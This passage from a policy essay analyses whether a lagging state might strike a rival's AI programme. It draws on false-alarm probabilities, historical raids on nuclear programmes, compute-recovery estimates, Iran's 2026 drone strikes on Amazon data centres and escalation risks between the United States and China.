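The argument is strongest against a treaty that limits what AI systems may do, and reassuring a rival might require less than verifying one. In the same collection, Kreps suggests that states could follow one another's progress through computing footprints, energy use and published evaluations, without intrusive inspections. They could probably confirm that no enormous new training run was under way, but they couldn't rule out that a smaller run had produced a breakthrough or that existing systems were already doing most of the research.

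Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. That could help a rival keep track of AI-enabled weapons, but it would do little to reduce the fear that motivates a preventive strike, because a leader could cross the threshold with a system built for civilian research.

They are more optimistic about seeing breakthroughs than about verifying limits. They assume that progress towards AGI will be fairly transparent, because private companies lead it and have commercial reasons to publicise it. This is more plausible for products than for research. A company wins customers by announcing a model it wants to sell, but may lose its advantage by revealing how quickly its AI is improving its next model.

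### How often would an alarm be false?

Suppose that 5% of AI programmes are near the threshold, and that a warning sign, such as a sudden large purchase of chips, appears in 90% of those programmes and in 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 programmes, 50 are near the threshold. The sign appears in 45 of those and in 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 warnings, or about 32%, come from programmes that are near the threshold.

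The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| What changes | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| 20% of programmes are near the threshold | 69% |
| Only 2% of the safe programmes show the sign | 70% |
| Leaders near the threshold manage to hide the sign half the time | 19% |
| A second, independent sign of the same quality also appears | 81% |

If "near the threshold" means that the leader would cross within a year, the laggard in the earlier timing example would strike once the chance of this passed 40%. It would therefore wait after one warning and attack after two. Attacking would be a mistake if the two warnings were not independent. With AI they often aren't, because chip purchases, power contracts and new buildings tend to arrive together, so a second warning may add very little to the first.

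The more programmes a government watches, and the longer it watches them, the more false alarms it will get. If it checks a programme once a year for ten years, and the programme stays harmless throughout, the sign in this example has a 65% chance of appearing at least once, assuming the checks are independent. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models. A laggard watching twelve harmless laboratories separately would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm each year, if the signs in different laboratories were unrelated.

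Better intelligence reduces the number of false alarms but may not make each alarm more trustworthy. In the example from Jelnov and colleagues, a "bomb" report is right only 53% of the time, whether the intelligence system is 90% or 99% accurate. A more accurate system raises fewer false alarms, but the suspect also builds less often, so correct reports fall in the same proportion. This is why the suspect's enemy sometimes ignores a warning from an excellent system.

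The absence of the sign is more informative. In the original example, only 5 of the 860 programmes without the sign (0.6%) are near the threshold. If leaders can hide the sign half the time, the share rises to about 3%, which may be too high for a government that believes its survival is at stake.

Nobody knows what the starting figure should be for AI. A government that believed the AI Futures Project's November forecasts might start well above 5%, and a single warning could then convince it. Predictable progress can therefore make a government more willing to believe an alarm, even if the alarm is no more accurate.

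### The observability problem

Hendrycks et al. propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which depends on states noticing a rival's bid for dominance in time to sabotage it. An article in AI Frontiers argues that Hendrycks et al. underestimate how hard it is to notice a bid in time. A false positive could lead to an unnecessary attack and retaliation, while a false negative could let the rival win.

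Besides the weakness of hardware as a measure, the commentary gives three reasons to expect such errors. A breakthrough might come too fast for anyone to detect and respond to. Research is spread over many laboratories, some with several sites, and intelligence services may be unable to follow them all. And spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal it, so the monitoring could cause a crisis. Another risk raised in the commentary is that a state will attack because it thinks its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence and is about to strike.

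Hendrycks and his co-authors had already accepted part of this. They want states to learn to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks data centres that only run consumer services. They think cyber-espionage against a rival's project would be relatively easy, and they expect AI-assisted verification to help if development later becomes less centralised. AI Frontiers objects that the verification tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

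The commentary's account of the two countries weakens its case where the United States leads. It describes security at American laboratories as "shockingly lax", so China, the likelier laggard, may have a fairly good view of them. Washington has a harder time seeing into Chinese laboratories because they have close ties to a government with few limits on counterintelligence, although the models that Chinese companies publish give outsiders something to study. An American government worried about a Chinese breakthrough would therefore be more exposed to the problem than a Chinese government worried about an American one.

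Mazarr's view of progress partly answers the worry about speed, because a rival has more chances to notice superintelligence if it arrives gradually. But gradual progress also gives the rival no clear moment to act, and Mazarr doubts that intelligence about another country's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He expects sabotage threats to produce a "hair-trigger" balance in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity. He still wants the United States to learn as much as it can about Chinese AI, because he thinks this knowledge would be calming if there were no standing threat to attack.

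Deterrence also doesn't need perfect observation. In the small example above, a 75% chance of discovery was enough to stop a state from arming. A government can raise its chance of discovering a dangerous programme by treating weaker evidence as a warning, but this also produces more false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of dangerous programmes instead of 90%, but now sees warnings in 40% of the harmless ones. With 5% of programmes near the threshold, only about 12% of its warnings would be real. Such close watch might well deter a leader from crossing the threshold, but the leader could also be attacked without having tried to cross it.

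AI Frontiers argues that the regime could work if states also tracked algorithms, model architectures, data efficiency, talent and energy, and set clear thresholds for action. Energy use is fairly easy to observe. Algorithms, model architectures and data efficiency are among the hardest for outsiders to see, so adding them to a list of indicators does not by itself solve the problem.

### Predictability and visibility together

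Mueller emphasises that the laggard's beliefs about the leader's progress matter more than the leader's actual speed. The table below therefore describes what the laggard thinks it can predict and see. It compares the relative risk of a strike in the four situations. A strike could be unlikely in all of them, since Burdette and Demelash judge the overall probability of preventive war to be low.

| | The leader's programme is easy to see | The leader's programme is hard to see |
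|---|---|---|
| Progress is easy to predict | The laggard has a deadline and visible targets. It bargains or prepares, and is most likely to strike shortly before the deadline. *Some evidence from nuclear cases; reasoning for AI.* | The laggard has a deadline but can't check how far the leader has got. It grows more suspicious and may attack too early or by mistake. *Some evidence on poor visibility; reasoning on the deadline and for AI.* |
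| Progress is hard to predict | The laggard watches and waits. It may react to a conspicuous event, such as the opening of a huge data centre. *Reasoning.* | The laggard has no deadline and few clear targets. It spies and tries to catch up, but one alarming report could cause a crisis. *Mostly reasoning, with weak support from the early Cold War.* |

The evidence for the top left cell comes from cases like Israel's attacks on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors. Neither target had nuclear weapons, so these cases probably overstate how willing China would be to attack the United States. Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests that the outcome in this cell could also be peace if the leader hasn't yet taken the dangerous step, because the leader would expect an attack and hold back.

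Iraq in 2003 is the main evidence for the top right cell. It shows that a government can attack to stop a programme that doesn't exist when it can't see well enough to be sure. It is much weaker evidence of how much an approaching deadline would add to the risk.

The bottom row is less well supported, though *Peaceful Uncertainty* gives it some theoretical backing. Standard models of commitment problems assume that states know how power will shift. In the paper's model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and commitment problems can still cause war, but less often than the standard models predict. The early Cold War crises also ended without a major war between the United States and the Soviet Union. This fits the bottom right cell, but there are other possible explanations, above all nuclear weapons.

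The American programme's data centres are easy to see, but much of its research is not. A Chinese government might therefore know what it could attack, and roughly when, without knowing whether the United States was close enough to the threshold to make an attack worth considering.

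## How far would a strike set the leader back?

A strike is only worth its risks if it gives the lagging state enough time. The best evidence on this comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and since June 2025 Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The attackers wrecked most of their targets, but that does not show how much time they gained.

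### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, the larger of two research reactors that France had sold to Iraq. The reactor had not yet started operating, and Israel wanted to stop Saddam Hussein from using it to make plutonium for a bomb. Israeli agents had already tried sabotage in 1979, when they set off explosions at a French plant and damaged reactor cores meant for Iraq.

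Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said the strike on Osiraq had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that it caused no substantial delay, because the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. An official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) thought the reactor might yield enough plutonium for one bomb every four years, if nobody noticed. French technicians worked at the site all the time, so someone probably would have noticed, and France could then have cut off the fuel. The US Congressional Research Service thought a single bomb would most likely take 10 to 30 years.

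The raid also made Saddam want a bomb more. He freed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had jailed in 1979, and told him to build one in secret. According to Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice, so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while the new programme continued hidden from them.

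Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which proved much harder. Reiter replies that in 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not solved several bomb-design problems, which would have delayed them with or without the reactor. He cites an estimate by David Albright, a former weapons inspector, that Iraq was on course to have enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

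*Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on newer Iraqi sources, supports part of each argument. It finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, and that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Reiter dates the weapons programme earlier, citing evidence that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. The Duelfer Report, the American investigation of Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, also connects the raid to the secret programme. It concludes that losing the reactor and failing to replace it "compelled" Iraq to pursue enrichment more secretly (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

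Barak's estimate of a 15-year delay is hard to defend, because it assumes that Iraq could have made plutonium quickly while its French suppliers were watching. Some delay is plausible. But if Iraq was close to a bomb in 1991, a much larger war and the inspections that followed stopped it, and Israel could not have counted on either in 1981.

### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, again before it started operating. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning about the plant, and few foreign leaders condemned the attack.

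The raid on Syria's reactor was the clearest success of the three, because Syria is not known to have built a replacement. For the same reason, it is hard to say how many years the raid gained. Fuhrmann notes that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes each depended on one main facility, and that neither country was about to build a weapon. Syria had also relied on foreigners for its reactor. An AI leader, by contrast, would have many data centres and companies that know how to build more.

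### Iran since June 2025

Iran is a better guide to AI than Iraq or Syria because it had several important sites and many trained people. Over 12 days in June 2025, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but days later MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reported an early finding by the Pentagon's intelligence agency that the delay was only "a few months".

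American intelligence agencies later estimated a somewhat longer delay, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). Before the attacks, they thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, but after two months of fighting the estimate had not changed. American forces had mostly attacked non-nuclear targets, and some analysts thought few major nuclear targets were left that anyone could safely destroy.

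The strikes therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need once it decided to build a bomb. They may not have delayed an actual bomb, because Iran may not have decided to build one. It denies wanting nuclear weapons, and American intelligence and the IAEA both think it stopped work on a warhead in 2003. In October 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had seen no attempt to repair any damaged site since June 2025 (*Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, Free Press Journal, 2026). As long as Iran doesn't rebuild, it remains nine months to a year from a bomb. The Iranian government may be holding back because it expects any new plant to be bombed too. If so, the attackers can preserve the extra six months only by staying ready to attack again.

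The uranium is a bigger problem. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. In Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), officials and experts say the strikes slowed the programme but didn't end it. They think most of the uranium survived, and that it would be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations says in the article that "the capability is largely still there".

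Nobody outside Iran can check how far the bombing set its nuclear programme back, because Iran has kept inspectors out of every site that was bombed. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November on another enrichment plant, which Iran declared the day before the bombing began in 2025. The IAEA had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing began, and it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

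So the attackers did a great deal of damage but lost sight of much of what remained, as had happened in Iraq after 1981. They haven't obviously gained in negotiations either. American analysts concluded in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

A lagging state that struck the leader's AI programme could expect the same loss of visibility. The leader would have good reason to move its research somewhere less conspicuous and stop publishing results. The laggard would then have worse evidence for deciding when to strike again than it had the first time.

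### The wider record

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) built a dataset of all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They found evidence that an attack, or serious consideration of one, was more likely if the two states had fought each other before, if the target had a highly autocratic government, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

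The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is almost certainly positive, but its size is very uncertain, since a 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues got the same estimate in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the result would hold in other data. The original data contain few attacks. In a separate survey that runs past 2000, Fuhrmann counts just over a dozen attacks since 1941. The survey also includes plans that were never carried out, such as India's in the 1980s to destroy a Pakistani enrichment plant.

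Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of condemnation abroad deterred states from attacking. Governments accepted serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. But none of the targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China both could.

The three conditions also fit an American attack on China better than a Chinese attack on the United States. The two countries fought in Korea and their interests diverge, but only China has an autocratic government. According to Fuhrmann, every state without nuclear weapons whose nuclear facilities were attacked was undemocratic. Along with Burdette and Demelash's argument about AI monopolies, this is a reason to take the risk of an American strike at least as seriously as that of a Chinese one.

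Attacks on nuclear facilities have usually brought modest gains. Across 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, the peacetime raids delayed the target's programme somewhat. The wartime raids delayed it less, because the attackers missed or didn't know where to aim. In November 1943, Allied bombers hit a Norwegian plant that supplied the German programme and set the plant's production back by a few months. In 1991, many American bombs missed Iraqi nuclear sites, and some plants survived partly because the United States did not know they existed.

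The attacks that worked best came well before the target was close to a bomb. A programme at that stage is small and depends on a few things that are hard to replace. But this is also when the attacker has the least evidence of a threat and the weakest legal case. In the earlier timing example, the laggard waits for as long as it safely can because the reason to strike may disappear. If the leader's programme gets harder to damage every year, waiting is worse for the laggard than that example assumes.

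### What survives an attack on an AI programme

A nuclear programme needs material that is slow and expensive to make. In Iran, the attackers could destroy the plants that made it but, as far as anyone knows, not the stockpile. The nearest equivalent in AI is a trained model, which takes months of computing to produce but is easy to copy. Developers save copies of a model as they train it. If they keep one at another site, a strike that destroys the chips during training erases only the work done since that copy was saved.

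A strike that destroyed most of the leader's chips would leave the leader with its best models and methods, its researchers, and some chips to run the models on. That is more than Iraq had when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The leader would also know that its approach works, so it would not have to repeat the experiments that failed.

Albright sees a limit to this argument. After Israel killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, he told Reuters that knowledge can't be bombed "but know-how certainly can be destroyed". By know-how he means practical skill that nobody writes down, and he thinks losing it makes an Iranian bomb much less certain to work as intended. AI companies depend on such skill too, especially for running very large training jobs. But as AI systems take over more of the research, more of the skill is in the models, which have backups. A leader close to the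 threshold would therefore probably lose less know-how in an attack than one whose research still depended on a few hundred people.

### A simple formula for the delay

Suppose an attack destroys a fraction *f* of the leader's computing capacity, and that capacity doubles every *D* years. The leader starts again with 1 − *f* of what it had. It is back at its old level after *n* doublings, where (1 − *f*) × 2ⁿ = 1, so

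time to regain the old level = *D* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)).

| Share of capacity lost | Doublings needed | If capacity doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60% | 1.3 | 8 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 20 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 40 months | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

A strike would delay a fast-growing leader only briefly, though this is the kind of leader a laggard has most to fear. If total capacity grew four- to fivefold a year, as training compute has, it would double every five or six months, and the leader would make up a 60% loss in seven or eight months.

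The formula assumes that capacity goes on doubling every *D* years from the lower level, so the leader reaches every later milestone late by the same amount. This could overstate the delay. If the factories were untouched and delivered chips as originally planned, the leader would regain its old level after only *D* × log₂(1 + *f*). With yearly doubling, recovering from a 90% loss would take 11 months instead of 3.3 years. The leader would be about four months behind its original schedule two years after the attack, and about two months behind after three years, because the new chips would far outnumber the ones it had lost.

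But war could easily make this estimate too optimistic. Private investors pay for most American data centres, and they and their insurers might be unwilling to back new ones while a rival was bombing them. A war that spread to Taiwan could cut off many of the world's advanced chips. If the doubling time stretched from one year to two, making up a 60% loss would take 2.6 years, and the leader would keep falling further behind its old schedule after that. Stopping all construction for a year would add a year to the recovery.

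Progress depends on algorithms as well as computing capacity. Suppose the number of chips doubles every year, while better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result. The leader's effective capacity then doubles every six months, and it makes up a 60% loss in about 8 months, instead of the 16 it would need with more chips alone. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so an attack would slow algorithmic progress too, and recovery in this example would take between 8 and 16 months.

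A government can also move the surviving chips to where they matter most. Suppose the leading developer used a quarter of the country's capacity before the attack, with the rest serving customers and other companies. If an attack destroys 60% of the country's capacity and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of what is left, the developer has 0.9 × 40% = 36% of the old total, more than it had before. The attacker would have to destroy over 72% of the country's capacity to leave the developer with less than it started with. A government that had just been attacked might accept this reallocation, even though the rest of the economy would suffer badly and companies that had lost their customers would have less money for new chips.

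### A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese AI

A published simulation models the same problem in more detail. It sets the amount of effective computing needed to reach two milestones, which are an AI that does research better than the best people, and superintelligence. It then forecasts when the United States and China will reach that amount, using a projection of chip supply and the AI Futures Project's model of how software improves. In the simulation, China has about 9% of the world's computing capacity by the time of the attack. An attack removes some of the target's capacity, and the delay is how much later the target then reaches each milestone.

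In the main runs, strikes destroy between 50% and 90% of the target country's computing capacity. The simulation also varies whether the supply of new chips falls, whether the attacker strikes once or repeatedly, and whether the target's government gives its surviving chips to the leading developer. It covers only attacks on computing, and assumes that the target keeps racing and pays whatever it takes to rebuild.

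Even very large attacks delay AI by only about one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is never more than three years. A single attack on existing computing capacity causes little delay, because each year adds more new capacity than the year before, and this soon makes up for most of the loss. Continued attacks cause much more delay, but they would amount to a long war. Giving the surviving chips to one developer cancels most of the delay from a fairly large attack. After some smaller attacks, that developer ends up with more computing capacity than it would have had without the attack.

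The attacker would have to hit dozens of sites to delay the leader by even a few years. According to the simulation, this would be almost infeasible for China against the United States. The United States has far more computing capacity, and China is much less able to use force at that distance. China also relies on imported chips, so disrupting the supply would hurt its own programme, and an American counterattack could leave it further behind than before.

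These results depend heavily on the forecasts behind them, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates by a year or more within 2026. The assumption that the target rebuilds despite any expense or opposition probably matters more. A country that stopped building because investors pulled out or voters objected would be delayed for longer than in the simulation. But an actual attacker would probably destroy less than 90% of a nuclear-armed rival's capacity. One to five years is best read as the delay that a successful attack might cause a determined target.

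Early attacks also work better than late ones in the simulation, which fits the record of attacks on nuclear programmes. By the time a government has proof of an intelligence explosion, most of the chips the leader needs will already be running. But if the government strikes before then, it risks a war over a danger that many of its own advisers may not believe in.

### Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres

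There is already a precedent for attacking data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones damaged three belonging to Amazon's cloud computing division. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026).

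Amazon divides its cloud into regions, each with several separate groups of data centres so that one can fail without stopping the others. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three groups in the Emirates went offline. According to the article, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure.

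Banks and other financial institutions lost services when drones struck Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* also lists payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the affected services. After a fire broke out at one of the Emirati sites, Amazon first expected to need at least a day to restore power, then warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage.

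Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres are good evidence that a state can put a data centre out of action and that repairs take a while, but weak evidence about whether a strike could stop an AI programme. Iran hit commercial cloud services in two small countries within easy reach, during a war that had already started. Customers in the region suffered a severe loss of service, but the sites were a small part of Amazon's worldwide capacity. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude, and did not disclose whether the attack affected them.

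The same data centre can hold an AI company's experiments and a bank's records, so an attack meant to slow down research would probably also disrupt a lot of ordinary life. The target's government would find that hard to ignore.

### Is sabotage easy?

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage to work because AI development depends on expensive, exposed equipment that takes a long time to replace. Defenders of their paper, replying to a critical article, go further and argue that governments already have the military means to watch and cripple any rival project that needs a huge concentration of chips. They also think automated AI research would probably take months to reach superintelligence, which would give a rival time to notice it and break it up.

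*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that a nuclear attack is almost certain to devastate its target, while nobody knows what an attack on an AI programme would achieve. Cyberattacks might not stop the work completely. The leader could rebuild its data centres, move its training to others, spread the work over many sites, or put the most important sites underground. An attacker that isn't confident of success may be easier to deter, because it would be risking war for an uncertain gain.

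Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as a successful strike. The Gulf attacks support the view that data centres are easy to damage. The simulation and the history of nuclear programmes support Wildeford and Delaney's view that damage is hard to turn into a lasting delay. Both views can be right, but a lagging state needs a lasting delay for its strike to succeed.

The defenders' one good reply is that they care about the gap between the two countries. A laggard doesn't have to stop the leader permanently if it can use the delay to catch up. The defenders even count the theft of model weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap without breaking anything. But a strike narrows the gap less than one might expect. Suppose the leader has 10 units of computing capacity and the laggard has 1, and a strike destroys 9 of the leader's units, leaving the two equal.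 If both were due to double their capacity within a year, and the leader's factories still deliver the 10 units they would have delivered without the strike, the leader ends the year with 11 units and the laggard with 2.

The defenders also admit that AI programmes may not stay this vulnerable. They suggest that states which value the stability of mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their chips concentrated in a few places. A leader that expected to be attacked would be more likely to spread them out. Iraq, Iran and North Korea all scattered and hid their nuclear facilities after Osirak, according to Reiter. But a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to hide than a laboratory, so there is a limit to how much the leader could scatter and hide its chips without slowing itself down.

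### How much is a few years' delay worth?

In the earlier bargaining example, where each side lost 3 by fighting, war was better than peace only if the laggard's victory lasted at least 16 years. None of the estimated delays is close to that long. A delay of one to five years could still be valuable if the laggard had a plan for using it, such as catching up, making its nuclear forces harder to destroy, or negotiating limits while the leader was weak.

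The case for a strike then depends on the chance that the delay makes the laggard safe for good, which may be much lower than the chance that its missiles hit the right buildings. In the earlier table on acceptable risk, the most worried government would accept a 38% risk of nuclear war if the chance of lasting safety was 60%, but only a 17% risk if that chance was 20%.

Even this overstates the case for striking, because it assumes that a failed strike leaves the original danger unchanged. After Osirak, Saddam put far more people and money into getting a bomb. An American government that China had just bombed would probably do the same with AI, and would be less inclined to use its lead with restraint. Suppose the laggard thinks it has a 20% chance of losing its independence if it waits, and that a failed strike would raise this to 50%. If the strike has a 60% chance of working, the chance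 that it fails and the laggard then loses its independence is 0.4 × 50% = 20%, the same as if it had waited. The laggard should then refuse to strike if doing so carries any risk of nuclear war. If a failed strike left the original danger unchanged, it would have accepted a risk of up to 13%.

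## How could a strike on AI facilities become a war between major powers?

A government that attacks a rival's data centres wants to slow down research and probably hopes to avoid a major war. But the rival decides how to respond, and it may see the strike as the start of a larger attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. If he is right, a strike can become a major war only through a series of decisions, and leaders could stop at any of them.

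### Sabotage that fails

The laggard would probably try covert sabotage first, because it is the least dangerous way to gain time. But Mueller points out that attacks subtle enough to hide may also achieve less. Sabotage could easily leave the laggard with almost the same deadline and alert the leader, which might tighten its security, spread out its equipment and speed up its research. These changes would make a later attack harder, so a laggard that still wanted to stop the leader would have a reason to strike openly, and soon. Israel moved from sabotage to bombing in this way against Iraq's Osirak reactor.

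The leading state might also blame the wrong country. A training run can fail without sabotage, and a criminal group or a third state could be behind a cyberattack. Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI would make large-scale deception easier, including by third parties, just when leaders had to decide quickly using huge streams of AI-generated data.

Secrecy also makes it easier to stop a conflict from escalating. If nobody has died and the public knows nothing, the leading state can protest in private or sabotage something in return. Mueller is certain that some attacks are too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure in advance which attacks those are. A lagging state could provoke one by mistake, for example if its cyberattack on a data centre's power supply also cut power to local hospitals.

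Role-playing exercises such as Intelligence Rising, in which players act out several years of an imagined AI race, give some idea of how people behave at this stage. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 of these games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising, that cybersecurity was critical, and that an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. This is weak evidence about real governments, because players don't face the real consequences of war and the designers decide what the imagined AI can do. Still, the trouble players had keeping agreements fits the bargaining theory's claim that rivals can find a deal more easily than they can rely on it.

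### An open strike and the response

An open strike small enough to look limited would gain the attacker little time, and a state that needed a longer delay would have to keep attacking. In the simulation described earlier, the attacker had to hit dozens of sites to delay the leader by even a few years. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

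When the first missiles landed, the leading state's government would not know whether the attack would stop at data centres. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* asks how far AI-enabled missile defence and data analysis will become entangled with the systems that control nuclear weapons. If they become entangled, destroying a data centre that supports missile defence or data analysis could look like an attempt to blind the country before a nuclear attack.

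The leader would want to prevent further strikes, but destroying the laggard's data centres in return might not achieve this. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to ruin a better one, so he thinks the leader would have to threaten something worse. An obvious choice is to attack the forces that carried out the strike. But China has missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so an American attack on Chinese launchers could destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent by mistake.

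The leader's best reason to hold back is that it is ahead. After a limited strike it would still have its models and researchers, and a long war could damage it far more than the strike did. It could retaliate once, announce that its retaliation was over, and rebuild. The laggard might accept this if it had gained the time it wanted. But the leader's public would have to tolerate a mild response to an attack on their country, and the laggard would have to believe that no further retaliation was coming.

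### Fear of the next attack

After a strike, both sides would have good reasons to expect more violence. The leader would know that one strike had not solved the laggard's problem, while the laggard would have made an enemy of a country that might soon have far more powerful weapons. Each might consider a preemptive strike on the other's armed forces, and the original quarrel over data centres would matter much less.

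Suppose a government rates the harm from suffering a nuclear attack at 100, and the harm from attacking first at 90, because the victim would retaliate. If nobody attacks, it suffers no harm. It should attack first only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival is about to. If AI seemed able to prevent enough of the retaliation to cut the harm from attacking first to 50, the government would only need to be more than 50% sure. The rival could do the same calculation and would become more suspicious.

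Fearon thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more likely source of nuclear danger than a planned attempt to disarm a rival. Some precautions governments might take would increase that danger. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a country afraid of losing its leaders to AI-guided drones might let more people order a nuclear launch. It might also build a "dead hand" system, which launches automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Both measures would make an attack on the country's leaders less useful, but an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

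According to the Modern War Institute article, Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for passing launch authority down the ranks if an attack cuts off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, have both promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, which is reassuring.

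A government that is confident its weapons would survive an attack can wait for better information, so Fearon recommends making nuclear forces harder to destroy. He also sees a mild benefit in cyber spying, because if each side suspects the other has broken into its military networks, neither can be sure a complicated attack would work.

### The nuclear alert of October 1969

In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear facilities, five years after China's first nuclear test. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) traces the crisis to 2 March, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small, uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. Mao Zedong wanted to deter Soviet aggression by showing that China would fight, but Moscow saw the ambush as aggression and apparently retaliated by starting a larger battle there on 15 March.

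Over the following months the Soviet government offered talks and hinted that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear sites. Beijing dismissed the threats until 27 August, when the director of the CIA told the press that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike. Chinese leaders took this as a sign that the danger was real and agreed to negotiate a few weeks later.

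The threat then frightened China's leaders more than Moscow probably intended. They began to suspect, with little reliable evidence, that the Soviet Union would use the talks as cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By the middle of October Mao and other leaders had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), the start of talks that month ended the nuclear crisis, although the two countries took more than a decade to settle the dispute.

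It isn't clear that Moscow ever decided to attack. Gerson calls the episode a rare success for nuclear threats, since they brought China to the negotiating table. On this view, the Soviet Union dropped the strike because it got what it wanted without one. China had little confidence in its few nuclear weapons, so it relied on its huge population and its readiness for a long conventional war to deter an attack. The historian Liu Chenshan offers another explanation, claiming that Moscow was on the brink of attacking and backed down only when Washington warned that an attack would start a third world war, according to History News Network's *USSR planned nuclear attack on China in 1969, claims Chinese historian*. This is one man's account, and Gerson does not include it in his summary of why the crisis ended.

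The 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict is the closest parallel to an attack between the United States and China, because both the Soviet Union and China already had nuclear weapons. Those weapons did not prevent the border fighting, and Gerson finds little sign that they influenced China's decision to start it. China also raised its military alert level after it had agreed to talk, so an offer to negotiate may not calm a government that already expects an attack.

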